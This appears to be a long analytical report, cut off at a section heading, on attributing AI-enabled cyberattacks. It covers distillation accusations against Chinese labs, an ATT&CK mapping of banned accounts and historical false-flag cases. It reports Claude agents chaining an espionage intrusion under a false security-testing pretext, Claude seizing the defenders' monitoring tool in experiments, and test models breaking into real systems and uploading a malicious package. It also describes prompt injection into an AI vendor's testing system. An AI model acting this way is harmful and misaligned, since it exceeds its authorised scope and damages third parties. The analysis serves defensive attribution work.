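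In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make its Kimi K3 model. The most specific rebuttal came from a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes his sarcastic reply that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. This is a good argument against Fable having been the basis of K3. It doesn't rule out distillation of older Claude models, or a smaller role for Fable, since a lab can add training data late in a model's development.

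The US agencies repeated the Fable claim in September, but Anthropic's report doesn't support it. Anthropic says the vast majority of the requests Moonshot relayed in the ten-day period went to Opus, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was Zhipu's. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic chose not to publish, or they may have repeated the White House's claim without much evidence of their own.

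Several AI experts quoted by Shen called the White House's accusations "political" and "reckless". They criticized the lack of evidence and said that copyright doesn't cover a model's output. The copyright objection is about whether distillation is theft, so even if it is right, it doesn't weaken the attribution. Fraudulent accounts would still break Anthropic's rules, and Kimi's customers would still have reason to object if Moonshot sent their data abroad without telling them.

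Critics also see a double standard. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing American labs for training on their work without permission. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Bloomberg that the company uses distillation too, but argued that doing it without authorisation lets competitors shorten their research and charge less. 林 points out that DeepSeek expressly allows others to distil its R1 model.

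### When the accuser is a competitor

Klein's argument also aligns with Anthropic's commercial interest, since Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek's models compete with Claude. Anthropic has a political interest as well. In February it argued that distillation strengthened the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, because labs need those chips to use what they collect. It also claimed that the Chinese labs' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models.

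Anthropic has much better evidence that the companies collected Claude's answers than that those answers improved their models. The millions of exchanges don't show how much a model improved. 林 makes a similar point about the relayed requests, saying that how far Moonshot and DeepSeek relied on Claude would depend on what share of their traffic they relayed and how much the outside data improved their models. Measuring the improvement would require comparing versions trained with and without Claude's answers, which only the accused companies could easily do.

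These interests give Anthropic a reason to exaggerate the scale and the harm, but less reason to name the wrong Chinese lab, because it competes with all of them. They may also affect where Anthropic looks. Every company it has named is Chinese, while Google found companies and researchers all over the world doing similar things. Chinese labs stand out because they have to use deception to reach Claude at all, so their being the only ones named doesn't show that nobody else distils it.

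Investigating a rival also lets a lab see that rival's work. Anthropic says it watched MiniMax's campaign from data generation to model launch, and DeepSeek's relayed requests exposed another technology company's full plans for a flagship AI programme. Security firms rarely compete with the groups they investigate, so older threat intelligence practice offers little guidance here. A lab should keep such material away from the staff who build its models and have this confirmed by an outside reviewer, who could also check the attributions.

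China's internet regulator may check some of Anthropic's claims. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the regulator is investigating whether the two companies sent sensitive user data to Claude. Dellinger's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims* (2026) reports that officials questioned executives from several labs before concentrating on those two. An investigation doesn't confirm Anthropic's account, and Dellinger wondered whether this one was a gesture before a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. But a published finding that Moonshot had relayed its customers' requests to Claude would be stronger evidence than anything Anthropic has released, because the regulator can demand the companies' server records and has no commercial reason to help Anthropic.

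## Sorting 832 banned accounts by attack technique

Labs can learn from attackers without identifying them. In June 2026, Anthropic published a study of 832 accounts it had banned for hacking, without naming anyone behind them. Anthropic sorted the accounts' activity using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques that many security teams already use.

### Tactics and techniques

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques that it describes as a common language for defenders, grounded in real-world observations (MITRE, 2026). The catalogue is a grid. Each column is a tactic, meaning a goal an attacker has at some stage, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords. The cells in a column are techniques for reaching that goal, and many of them divide into sub-techniques. For example, developing malware (T1587.001) is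 a sub-technique of Develop Capabilities (T1587). The columns roughly follow the order of an attack, but Rees, in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, warns students not to read them as a timeline, because attackers skip columns and return to earlier ones.

The numbers let organisations compare cases that they describe in different words. A bank might report that an intruder "dumped" passwords from a server's memory, while a hospital reports that someone harvested credentials with a well-known tool. If both record T1003, an analyst elsewhere can find both cases and look up ways to detect the technique. Anthropic was able to contribute eleven months of its data to Verizon's annual report on data breaches partly because both companies use the catalogue. Labs can also provide data for columns that victims rarely see, such as the one that includes malware development.

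### From chat logs to technique numbers

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They left out accounts when Anthropic didn't know enough about their activity to classify it. For each remaining account, they produced a summary of what the user had done, identified the techniques it described and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations, covering 482 different techniques and all 14 tactics in that version. The median account had 16 techniques.

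The choice of accounts affects every percentage in the study. Analysts have plenty of code to classify when someone spends a week building malware with Claude, but they may find no identifiable attack technique in three ordinary questions about a router. The results therefore describe attackers who revealed a lot to Claude, and those attackers may not be typical.

The mapping also puts different events under the same technique number. Suppose one user asks Claude to write a program that steals passwords from memory, and another has a Claude agent run such a program on a hospital's server. Both could count as T1003, although only the second user certainly has a victim. The published totals don't separate advice, finished code and commands that Claude carried out, or show how many requests Claude refused. Analysts who map evidence from a victim's network have less need for these distinctions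 because the intruder has already acted, but a lab should record them beside each technique.

The table gives the share of accounts that used Claude for some of the main activities.

| Activity | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening security tools | 54.9% |
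| Hiding malicious code inside a legitimate program as it runs | 30.3% |
| Moving from one machine to others in a network (lateral movement) | 6.5% |

Most of these attackers wanted help with preparation. Some used Claude to move through victims' networks (54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent), and others may have done so without it. In the second half of the year, capability development fell by 12 per cent, while searching for user accounts on a system rose by 8.9 per cent and automated data theft by 6.2 per cent. This suggests that some attackers had started using Claude inside the networks they broke into, but the changes are modest, and the most common techniques stayed much the same.

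### A score out of 100

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score with three parts. "Threat" (up to 35 points) covers the user's intent, technical skill and efforts to avoid detection, along with any other intelligence about them. "Vulnerability" (up to 35) covers how much the model could help with the requested harm and how easily the user could automate it. "Impact" (up to 30) covers actual or possible consequences.

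Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack that lacks any of them should fail. Guru and colleagues added them instead, so that a case would remain visible if one part was missing or unclear. One of their examples is an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread between computers. Suppose this user gets 0 out of 35 for threat, 30 out of 35 for vulnerability and 15 out of 30 for impact (these figures are invented). The scores add up to 45, but their product is zero, so under the traditional formula nobody would look at the account.

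A user with no bad intent might still get a few points for threat, since intent is only one of the things the threat score covers. Even then, multiplying the parts would give the case a low score. With 5 points for threat, the sum would be 50, but the product would be only about 6 on a scale of 100.

But adding could also give a score of 45 or 50 to an honest security tester who builds the same exploit for a client. Such a score justifies looking at an account but is a poor reason to ban it. Guru and colleagues say their scores measure how concerning a case is and do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

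### More risk, or a different measurement

The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues concluded that more attackers were using AI and that their actions carried higher risk, but acknowledged that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

Changes in Claude could also explain part of the rise in scores. The vulnerability part of the score depends on what the model can do, and Anthropic released stronger models during the year, so the same request might have scored higher in 2026 than in 2025. That would be a real increase in danger, but it wouldn't mean that attackers had become more ambitious. Anthropic also gives more points for Claude Code and API access than for ordinary chat, so if more of the later accounts used Claude Code, that would also have raised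 their scores.

The jump may also exaggerate the change in a typical account. If the two halves contained similar numbers of accounts, about 45 per cent of all accounts were medium risk or higher, so the boundary for medium risk must be close to the median score. A rise of a few points could then move many accounts across it. The average score for each half would show how much of the jump came from such small rises.

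Anthropic's safety classifiers help to find accounts and also supply some of the impact points. Since the study, Anthropic has been expanding the classifiers to catch the techniques that go with high scores, so a second study might find more lateral movement even if attackers' behavior had not changed.

Outsiders can't yet check whether the scores are sensible. Anthropic could give independent analysts a sample of anonymised summaries, ask them to rank the accounts by risk without seeing the scores, and publish how well the rankings agree. It could also break down the results for each half of the year by model and interface.

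### Skill and the number of techniques

In this study, attackers' technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of their risk score, although security analysts often use skill to judge how dangerous attackers are. The correlation was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between the number of techniques and the score was 0.27. Each factor therefore accounts for only 7 or 8 per cent of the variation in risk (the square of its correlation).

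Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score before comparing the score with skill, so that they weren't partly comparing skill with itself. But Claude graded skill from users' prompts and tools, and errors in its grades would weaken the correlation. The selection of accounts might weaken it further. If Anthropic notices people either because they are skilled or because they are doing something especially harmful, the sample will lack unskilled users with minor aims, and skill and harm will look less closely related than they are among attackers in general.

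The results for different interfaces hint at this. Users restricted to ordinary chat had about the same risk scores as Claude Code users, even though Anthropic gives chat fewer points. The chat users must have scored higher on something else, perhaps because Anthropic notices only those who do something alarming.

Lateral movement was a better guide to risk. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The difference is partly due to Anthropic's scoring, which gives lateral movement one of the highest risk weights. The result is still useful for deciding which accounts to investigate first, since someone who asks for help moving between machines may already be inside a victim's network.

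### GTG-1002's thirty techniques

GTG-1002, the suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025, scored the maximum of 100, but counting techniques would not have singled it out. It used 30, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk accounts.

Guru and colleagues say the group stood out because Claude chained the steps together on its own. Claude used a flaw in a public web server to pass commands into the victim's internal cloud network, collected access keys there and used them to reach other systems. It also adapted to unfamiliar infrastructure. ATT&CK had numbers for the individual steps but not for choosing each step based on the previous one.

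The table shows how analysts could record this. The techniques come from MITRE's and Anthropic's mappings of the campaign. The last column has no equivalent in ATT&CK and is based on Anthropic's descriptions.

| Step | ATT&CK technique | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the target's public systems | Active Scanning (T1595) | Claude |
| Break in through the web server | Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) | An operator approved it |
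| Explore the internal network | Network Service Discovery (T1046) | Claude |
| Compress the data | Archive Collected Data (T1560) | Claude |
| Download the data | Exfiltration Over Web Service (T1567) | An operator |

The last column would distinguish GTG-1002 from someone who asked Claude about the same five techniques on five different evenings. Analysts would also need to note whether each choice depended on earlier results, since a simple script can run five steps in a fixed order.

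Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but it doesn't come from the score. A total of 100 requires full marks in all three parts, and none of them measures chaining directly. The closest measure is the extra points for interfaces that allow automation, and 80 per cent of the accounts in the study used Claude Code. Anthropic had also investigated GTG-1002 at length before it devised the score, so the case can't show that the score would have found the group.

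Google Threat Intelligence Group provides better support. It described a suspected China-linked actor that used an agent framework called Hexstrike against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The framework recorded which systems an attacker could reach and switched between scanning tools according to its own reasoning.

MITRE's entry on GTG-1002, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, cites Anthropic's November report for every technique, so it adds no independent evidence. It lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques but leaves out three that Guru and colleagues later mentioned, including the compression of stolen data. MITRE probably had only the public report, whereas Anthropic had its logs. Two analysts can therefore produce different lists for the same attack, and a small difference in the number of techniques may reflect the analysts' evidence more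 than the attackers' behavior.

### What MITRE has changed

Guru and colleagues wanted MITRE to add categories that span the existing columns and cover autonomous decisions. Anthropic said in June that it was discussing this with MITRE.

MITRE had already added some AI techniques in version 19, released in April. The security company SCYTHE highlighted two of them, Query Public AI Services and Generate Content. Version 20 followed on 13 October. According to the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), it includes more AI techniques and a campaign in which attackers used AI to help breach Mexican government systems. The new entries that Rees lists include direct prompt injection, which means giving a model malicious instructions openly, and indirect prompt injection, which means hiding them in material the model reads.

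These entries record that attackers used AI or attacked it, but not how much of the operation the AI ran. The main grid had 15 tactics in both versions, so MITRE has not added Anthropic's categories as new columns.

It may be right not to. A stolen password gives the same access whether a person or an agent uses it, and defenders can detect it in the same way. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports on research that found AI increasing the speed and scale of attacks without replacing familiar methods. But speed affects how defenders should respond, because an alert that someone reads the next morning is little use against an agent that finishes in an hour. Noting whether a person or an agent made each decision, as in the table above, would give defenders this information without changing the columns.

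Changes to ATT&CK's columns also make studies harder to compare. The largest category in Anthropic's study was Defense Evasion, which appeared in 84.4 per cent of accounts. MITRE had split that category into Stealth and Defense Impairment five weeks before the study came out (*Updates*, April 2026). *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* (Bergeron and Robbins, 2025) describes this as a regular problem, because MITRE updates ATT&CK twice a year and work based on older versions goes out of date. Unless Anthropic republishes its figures under the new headings, anyone comparing them with newer results will have to translate the categories first.

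MITRE has a separate catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems, such as tricking a company's AI assistant into sending out customer records. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists new techniques for attacking agents, such as stealing login details from an agent's settings. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) used ATLAS to map incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and charted the order of the steps to find those that attackers rely on. By May, the Center had moved ATLAS to monthly releases, which help it keep up with new attacks but will make comparisons over time even harder.

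A lab may need both ATLAS and ATT&CK to classify one case. GTG-1002 pretended to be testing security, which resembles the ATLAS technique of direct prompt injection. MITRE's *Direct* defines that technique broadly enough to include misusing a model to produce harmful content. Claude's subsequent actions against the victims belong in ATT&CK.

### Catalogues for fraud and biological misuse

ATT&CK is a poor fit for most fraud because a fraudster can persuade someone to send money without breaking into anything. MITRE has begun to fill this gap. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025) mentions a behaviour-based model of fraudsters' techniques and AADAPT, a catalogue of threats to cryptocurrency. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* cover F3, a fraud catalogue.

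Fraud suits this approach because fraudsters repeat the same steps and different organisations see different steps. In the invented parcel scam, the AI lab sees someone drafting the message, the phone company carries the texts and the bank sees the stolen cards in use. A common set of numbers would help them recognise that they are seeing the same scam. Labs would also need to record whether a person or a model was talking to the victims, because a model can hold far more conversations at once.

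Biological misuse is harder to catalogue. ATT&CK draws on a large number of known intrusions, but there have been few biological attacks to learn from, and much of the preparation would look like ordinary research. A detailed public list of techniques might also help attackers more than defenders.

A public catalogue could instead use broad stages, such as planning and obtaining materials, and focus on how users behave. It might list lying about an employer, splitting a refused question into innocent-looking parts, or asking how to get around a supplier's checks. Analysts would have to consider these behaviours together, because a student might rephrase a refused question in good faith but would have less reason to invent a laboratory as well. Labs and vetted biologists could keep the scientific details in a restricted version.

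## Attribution failures: planted evidence, borrowed infrastructure and misread logins

ATT&CK records what attackers did, but analysts also use techniques, tools and internet addresses as clues to who the attackers were. These clues have misled experienced investigators. An attacker can forge them or work through someone else's servers, and sometimes there is no attacker. AI labs face versions of all three problems.

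### Olympic Destroyer's copied header

On the evening of 9 February 2018, as the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware spread through the networks of the organisers and their suppliers. It took the official website offline, so visitors couldn't print their tickets, and it cut off the Wi-Fi. It also stopped the ski lifts at a nearby resort. Researchers called the malware Olympic Destroyer, and within days they found clues pointing to three countries.

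| Clue | Pointed to | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| It deleted logs and backups much as NotPetya, a 2017 attack on Ukraine, had done | Russia | The commands were already public |
| It shared 18.5 per cent of its code with a password stealer that the group APT3 uses | China | Both contained code from Mimikatz, a free tool |
| It created encryption keys with a function that researchers had seen only in the group APT10's malware | China | Attackers can copy a function, and researchers can only compare malware they have |
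| It looked for a file called evtchk.txt, and hackers who robbed Bangladesh's central bank had used evtchk.bat | North Korea | Researchers had published the earlier name |
| It erased only the start of large files, as the bank robbers' malware did | North Korea | Researchers had published the routine |

Cisco Talos, the research team that first noticed the resemblance to NotPetya, later reviewed the clues and found them contradictory. Microsoft said the malware contained an exploit that NotPetya had also used, then withdrew the claim. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) named no culprit and suggested that somebody might have mixed the clues on purpose.

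Securelist's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* describes what looked like much better evidence, found by the Russian security company Kaspersky. Microsoft's programming tools write a hidden block of data, called the Rich header, into most Windows programs. It lists the tools that built the program and how many pieces each one contributed, so it can work as a fingerprint of the programmer's set-up. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component exactly matched one from the Lazarus Group, North Korea's best-known hackers, and matched no other file that Kaspersky had.

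The researchers thought this was too good to be true. Kim Jong-un's sister had attended the opening ceremony, which made a North Korean attack on it unlikely. Lazarus also protected parts of its malware with passwords of 30 or more characters, while Olympic Destroyer's password was "123". So they tested whether the header fitted the program it was in.

A companion post on Securelist describes the test. The header listed Visual Studio 6, a set of tools from the 1990s, but the program referred to a Windows component that didn't exist then and began with instructions that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. When the researchers built similar code with the 2010 tools, they got a completely different header. The attackers must have copied the header from a Lazarus file. Kaspersky published the fingerprints of both files so that others could repeat the comparison and wouldn't have to trust a Russian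 company's account.

Kaspersky also found a second copy of the wiper, which somebody in France had uploaded to a malware-scanning site. This one seemed to have a genuine header, and it lacked the original's one-hour delay before shutting computers down. Its timestamp was nearly two hours later than the start of the attack on the ski resorts. The attackers had probably rushed it out and forgotten to forge its header.

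Kaspersky's Vitaly Kamluk said in a story carried by SBS that he didn't know who the attackers were, only that they had planted the fingerprint. Kaspersky considered whether Lazarus had framed itself but thought this unlikely. It also noticed that the attackers had used the same VPN and hosting companies as Fancy Bear, a Russian military intelligence group, and wondered whether somebody was framing Fancy Bear too.

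The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) announced charges over Olympic Destroyer, NotPetya and other attacks. The six officers belonged to Unit 74455, which researchers call Sandworm. Fancy Bear is a different GRU unit, so the VPN and hosting clue had led to the right organisation but the wrong team. The indictment alleges that the Olympic Destroyer attackers studied Lazarus malware for months to imitate it, and that they logged into a server in Moscow after the attack to look for news about it.

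According to the indictment, the attackers set off the wiper at an IT supplier at about 7:42 pm Korean time, or 10:42 GMT, which matches the second copy's timestamp in Kaspersky's findings. The two accounts probably describe the same event, but prosecutors may have taken the time from the file, in which case the accounts aren't independent. The charges are accusations, and the indictment doesn't explain how investigators learned what happened on the Moscow server, but it is still much better evidence than a resemblance between two pieces of malware.

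An AI lab might discover a forgery like this sooner than Kaspersky could. If the officers had asked a chatbot to take apart Lazarus's malware and copy its features, the lab would have a record of their requests. But a user who expects the lab to investigate can plant clues there too, for example by writing in Korean, working Pyongyang office hours or claiming to have a North Korean employer. Machine translation makes writing in Korean easy, but keeping up the act through months of routine work is harder.

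Labs that use AI to sort cases should test it specifically on forgeries. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 language models on a range of threat intelligence tasks in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*. The models scored between 0.29 and 0.68 out of 1 at detecting false flags, on a measure that penalises both missed forgeries and false alarms. GPT-5 did best. Newer models are probably better, but a lab would need to check.

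### One model imitating five groups

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could imitate state hackers without months of preparation. An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled and patient hacking group. They had Claude Opus 4.6 play five groups in turn: Fancy Bear, Cozy Bear and Sandworm from Russia, APT41 from China, and Lazarus. For each group, they wrote a few thousand words of instructions based on its ATT&CK page.

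Each version of Claude attacked two practice networks. One resembled a technology company's offices, and the other linked a healthcare provider and a government agency. A second AI, given a half-hour head start, defended the network. The defender was also Claude Opus 4.6 in half of the runs and a smaller model in the other half. Five groups, two networks and two defenders gave 20 runs of about six hours each.

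Claude broke into the company network in all ten attempts and took over between 2 and 12 machines. On the other network, which had stronger barriers between its parts, it took over no machines in nine of the ten runs. In the remaining run it took over two, after the defender's session had ended.

Balassone and colleagues then compared Claude's techniques on the company network with each group's documented profile. Cozy Bear's profile included 33 of the 41 techniques that Claude had used, a match of 80 per cent. The lowest match was 55 per cent, for Lazarus. They concluded that the imitations could plausibly pass for the real groups and that "false-flag operations become trivially accessible" to anyone with a suitable model, and their title refers to the "collapse" of attribution by technique.

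The percentages don't support such a strong conclusion, because groups' profiles overlap. The paper's lists for the five groups share more than a dozen techniques, including running PowerShell commands, logging in over SSH and copying a Windows network's password database. Most competent intruders in an office network would use some of these. The Lazarus version might have matched Fancy Bear's profile nearly as well as Lazarus's, but Balassone and colleagues don't report that comparison. They also didn't run Claude without a group to imitate. If it had still matched Lazarus's profile at 50 per cent, the instructions would have made little difference.

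Balassone and colleagues found that all five versions started in much the same way, by scanning the network and guessing passwords. In eight of the ten company runs, Claude took over Velociraptor, the defenders' own monitoring tool, and used it to send commands, though none of the profiles had told it to. Differences between the groups appeared only later in the attacks, and they describe the overall results as too generic to tell apart. Attacks this generic make poor false flags, because an investigator who saw several break-ins through Velociraptor might suspect that the attackers were using the same AI tool, and would have little reason to blame North Korea.

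The paper lists further reasons for caution. All the main runs used one attacking model and one framework for directing it, although an early check with another framework gave similar matches for Fancy Bear and Cozy Bear. The experiment covered five of the more than 140 groups documented in ATT&CK. The practice networks had no phones, cloud services or industrial equipment, which some of the groups are known for attacking. Claude also wrote no custom malware, whereas malware supplied most of the clues in the Olympic case.

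The experiment didn't test whether analysts would blame the wrong group. Researchers could test this by giving analysts evidence from real and imitated attacks without telling them which was which. Most of the people who ran the experiment work for Alias Robotics, which makes the framework and the smaller defending model, so the company benefits if people think AI attackers are formidable. The results do show that a match with a published profile is weak evidence, since anyone can give the profile to a model. Imitation was already a risk in 2018, but copying a group's habits now takes much less work.

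The lab that runs the model may also detect the impersonation. The instructions in this experiment named the group Claude was supposed to imitate, and an investigator at Anthropic could have read them. An attacker could avoid this by using an open-weight model.

### Russian spies using Iranian tools

Attackers who take over another group's tools don't have to imitate that group. In November 2017, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about two pieces of malware, Neuron and Nautilus, which it had found alongside Snake, a tool of the suspected Russian group Turla. NCSC's *Turla group using Neuron and Nautilus tools alongside Snake malware* calls them "another component of the wider Turla campaign".

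In *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019), the NCSC and the US National Security Agency concluded that malware tools used by Turla were very likely Iranian. The Iranians almost certainly didn't know that Turla was using them. Turla had broken into an Iranian group's systems and copied its code, passwords and lists of victims. It also sent its own malware to targets through Iranian control servers. A victim who traced one of these attacks back to the server could easily have blamed Iran.

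The agencies worked this out by examining more victims and the order of events. On some computers, the malware had been installed from an internet address that researchers had linked to Iranian hackers, and Turla's servers had connected to the malware later. Turla had also scanned more than 3,500 internet addresses for an Iranian backdoor. If the two groups had been working together, Turla could have asked where the backdoors were. Months earlier, according to SecurityWeek, the security firm Symantec had reported Turla's use of an Iranian control server and called it a likely hostile takeover.

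### Stolen keys at an AI lab

A stolen API key, the code that lets a customer's software use a model, hides an attacker from an AI lab in much the same way. Anthropic says the thief also gets something to sell and computing power that someone else pays for.

GTG-50029, the French-speaking hacktivist who collected exposed keys, used only those keys for a month. In spring 2026 the hacktivist attacked European political parties, news organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had gained internal access to at least 14. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, some of which included people's political opinions, and built a dark web search engine where visitors could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted movement.

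To connect requests made with several companies' keys, an analyst would have to find the same tools, files or targets under each key. This evidence can show that the requests belonged to one campaign, but it is less reliable for determining how many people were involved. Anthropic says one person built the search engine and refers to a single actor, but uses the plural "hacktivists" in its heading. It doesn't explain how it ruled out a second person using the same files.

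GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, attacked hotel booking and financial technology companies before turning to the AI industry. In one of the earlier attacks, the criminal took about 26 gigabytes of data and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The criminal later planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which exposed the vendor's keys for several AI providers. The attack software then switched from its own keys to the vendor's and continued attacking the vendor and others. In a later campaign, the criminal tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in four days to get access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed.

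Keys stolen from an AI vendor could be unusually good cover, since a company that tests models might send hostile prompts for legitimate reasons. But if the attacker switches keys during a task, the switch is useful evidence, much like the order of connections in the Turla case. If a task begins under one key and continues under another with the same files and targets, the second key's owner may well be a victim. The first key's owner is a better suspect, unless the attacker stole that key too.

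Banning the owner of a stolen key cuts off a victim while the thief moves on to another key. Replacing the key is fairer but may not work for long. Anthropic describes a fake discount AI service whose software stayed on its customers' computers and stole their new logins after the old ones stopped working, so the same innocent company could come under suspicion more than once.

### A login from Russia

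In November 2011, a water pump failed at a small utility near Springfield, Illinois. A technician checked the control system's logs and found that someone had logged in from a Russian internet address five months earlier. A state intelligence centre reported that hackers had broken into the system and damaged the pump. The national press soon described the incident as possibly the first foreign cyberattack to damage American infrastructure.

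The login belonged to Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system. He told Wired that he had been on a family holiday in Russia when the utility asked him to look at some data. His username was in the log beside the Russian address, but nobody called him before the centre issued its report. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security later found no evidence of a break-in.

The username was evidence of an authorised login and should have made the centre doubt its theory. The centre instead suggested that hackers had stolen login details from a software company, which was possible but meant treating the username as evidence of a second crime. The centre also had little reason to connect a November pump failure with a login in June.

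Location is an even worse clue at an AI lab, because many honest users connect through VPNs, for privacy or because their employers require it. Location was also misleading in the Olympic investigation. Securelist describes a control server in Argentina that somebody had bought from a Bulgarian reseller, using a Norwegian VPN address. A related web domain had contact details in Sweden, and its email address led to a small network in Kazakhstan. The United States later charged officers who lived in Russia, and none of these clues had led there.

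A change of location can be more useful than the location itself. If an account that normally connects from Lyon connects from Minsk, the owner may be travelling or someone may have stolen the key. A traveller will probably keep doing much the same work, so a lab can check whether the language, projects and software changed too. If they did, the lab has a good reason to ask the owner what happened.

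### Break-ins during model tests

The Illinois case involved no break-in, but in 2026 there were several real break-ins that no malicious person had ordered. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its September assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real, but found no attempt at concealment.

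An investigator working for one of the victims might have looked for a spy or a criminal, because the break-ins had techniques and victims like any other attack. But the testers hadn't meant to attack those victims, so calling the incident espionage would be wrong. The organisation running a test may still be responsible for the damage, so Lin's distinction between the operator and the party ultimately responsible is useful here.

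The prompts alone wouldn't show whether the activity was an attack, an exercise or a mistake. GTG-1002 falsely told Claude it was testing companies' defences. Balassone and colleagues told Claude it was in a practice network, which was true. In Anthropic's incidents, the testers believed what they told the models, but it was false. To tell these cases apart, a lab needs records from outside the conversation, such as a test plan and a list of permitted targets.

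A test in which the attacker imitates a known hacking group would be even more confusing. Balassone and colleagues say their practice networks had no connection to the internet. But if they had made the same kind of configuration error as Anthropic, a real company might have found an intruder imitating Lazarus.

### Sophistication as a clue

Analysts have often treated skill as a sign of state backing. Anthropic argues that this no longer works, comparing the hacktivist GTG-50029 with the ShinyHunters affiliates and the Russian espionage group GTG-20006. All three built their own tools, attacked many victims and handled amounts of data that would once have required a team.

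Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 per cent of state operations and 5 per cent of criminal ones used to have these features. Finding them would have multiplied the odds that the attacker was a state rather than a criminal by 12. If AI raised the figures to 80 and 40 per cent, finding them would only double those odds. With 20 criminal operations for every state one, the chance that an attack with these features came from a state would fall from about 38 per cent to about 9 per cent.

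Anthropic's cases can't show what the real figures are, because it chose them for being notable and all three actors used Claude, which could have made their methods more alike. Its claim is still convincing as a warning, since one skilled campaign by an individual shows that such campaigns don't require a state. It is less convincing if it means analysts can learn nothing from an attacker's skill.

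An attacker's carefulness may still be a useful clue. Anthropic says frkoo, one of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, exposed a server's address and several access codes despite running a large automated operation. Balassone and colleagues found that Claude did not attempt traditional evasion, such as disguising its traffic or removing traces, even when imitating groups known for it. An attacker might fix this by giving the model better instructions, so carefulness may not remain useful for long.

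Anthropic suggests that intent is now the main difference between state and criminal groups, but investigators have to infer intent from what attackers do, and attackers can disguise their actions. NotPetya demanded $300 in bitcoin like ordinary ransomware, but according to the US Department of Justice, the Russian officers behind it couldn't have unlocked the files of victims who paid. Leaking data doesn't prove that someone is a hacktivist either. The department also accused the same officers of hack-and-leak efforts against Emmanuel Macron's party before the 2017 French election. GTG-50029's leaks are consistent with hacktivism, but a state that wanted to embarrass the same politicians might have published similar material.

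### Checks before naming anyone

Each failure suggests a question that a lab's investigators could answer before they name anyone.

| Failure | Question | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Olympic Destroyer | Does the clue fit the rest of the evidence? | Compare the user's claimed identity with payments, working hours and any hurried sessions |
| Synthetic APTs | Does the clue fit other groups equally well? | Compare the techniques with several groups' profiles and with an AI agent that isn't imitating anyone |
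| Turla and stolen keys | Has more than one person used this account, key or server? | Put its activity in date order and search for the same files under other keys |
| Illinois | Is there an innocent explanation? | Ask the account holder about the login |
| Model tests | Was somebody running a test? | Compare the time and network address with the records of labs and testing companies |

Contacting the account holder is often the quickest check, but it could alert a guilty user. A lab that suspects a business customer's key has been stolen can call the customer's security team, using contact details recorded before the suspicious activity began. With an individual suspect, it may be better to save the evidence and try the other checks first.

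For the last check to work, labs and testing companies would have to record when their tests ran and which addresses they used, and someone would have to answer victims' questions about those records. An attacker could pose as a victim to learn about the tests, so the organisation holding the records should say only whether a test matches the time and address that the person asking supplies.

Kaspersky noticed the matching header on 13 February 2018, four days after the attack, but didn't publicly blame Lazarus while it investigated. A lab can warn targets before it finishes these checks. If it suspects a key was stolen, it can also suspend the key and leave the owner's account open.

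## Sharing indicators: the Grizzly Steppe list and automated feeds

Once a lab trusts its evidence, it can warn others by publishing indicators. A careless list can do harm. In December 2016, one published by the US government led to a national scare about the electricity grid within about a day.

### Grizzly Steppe

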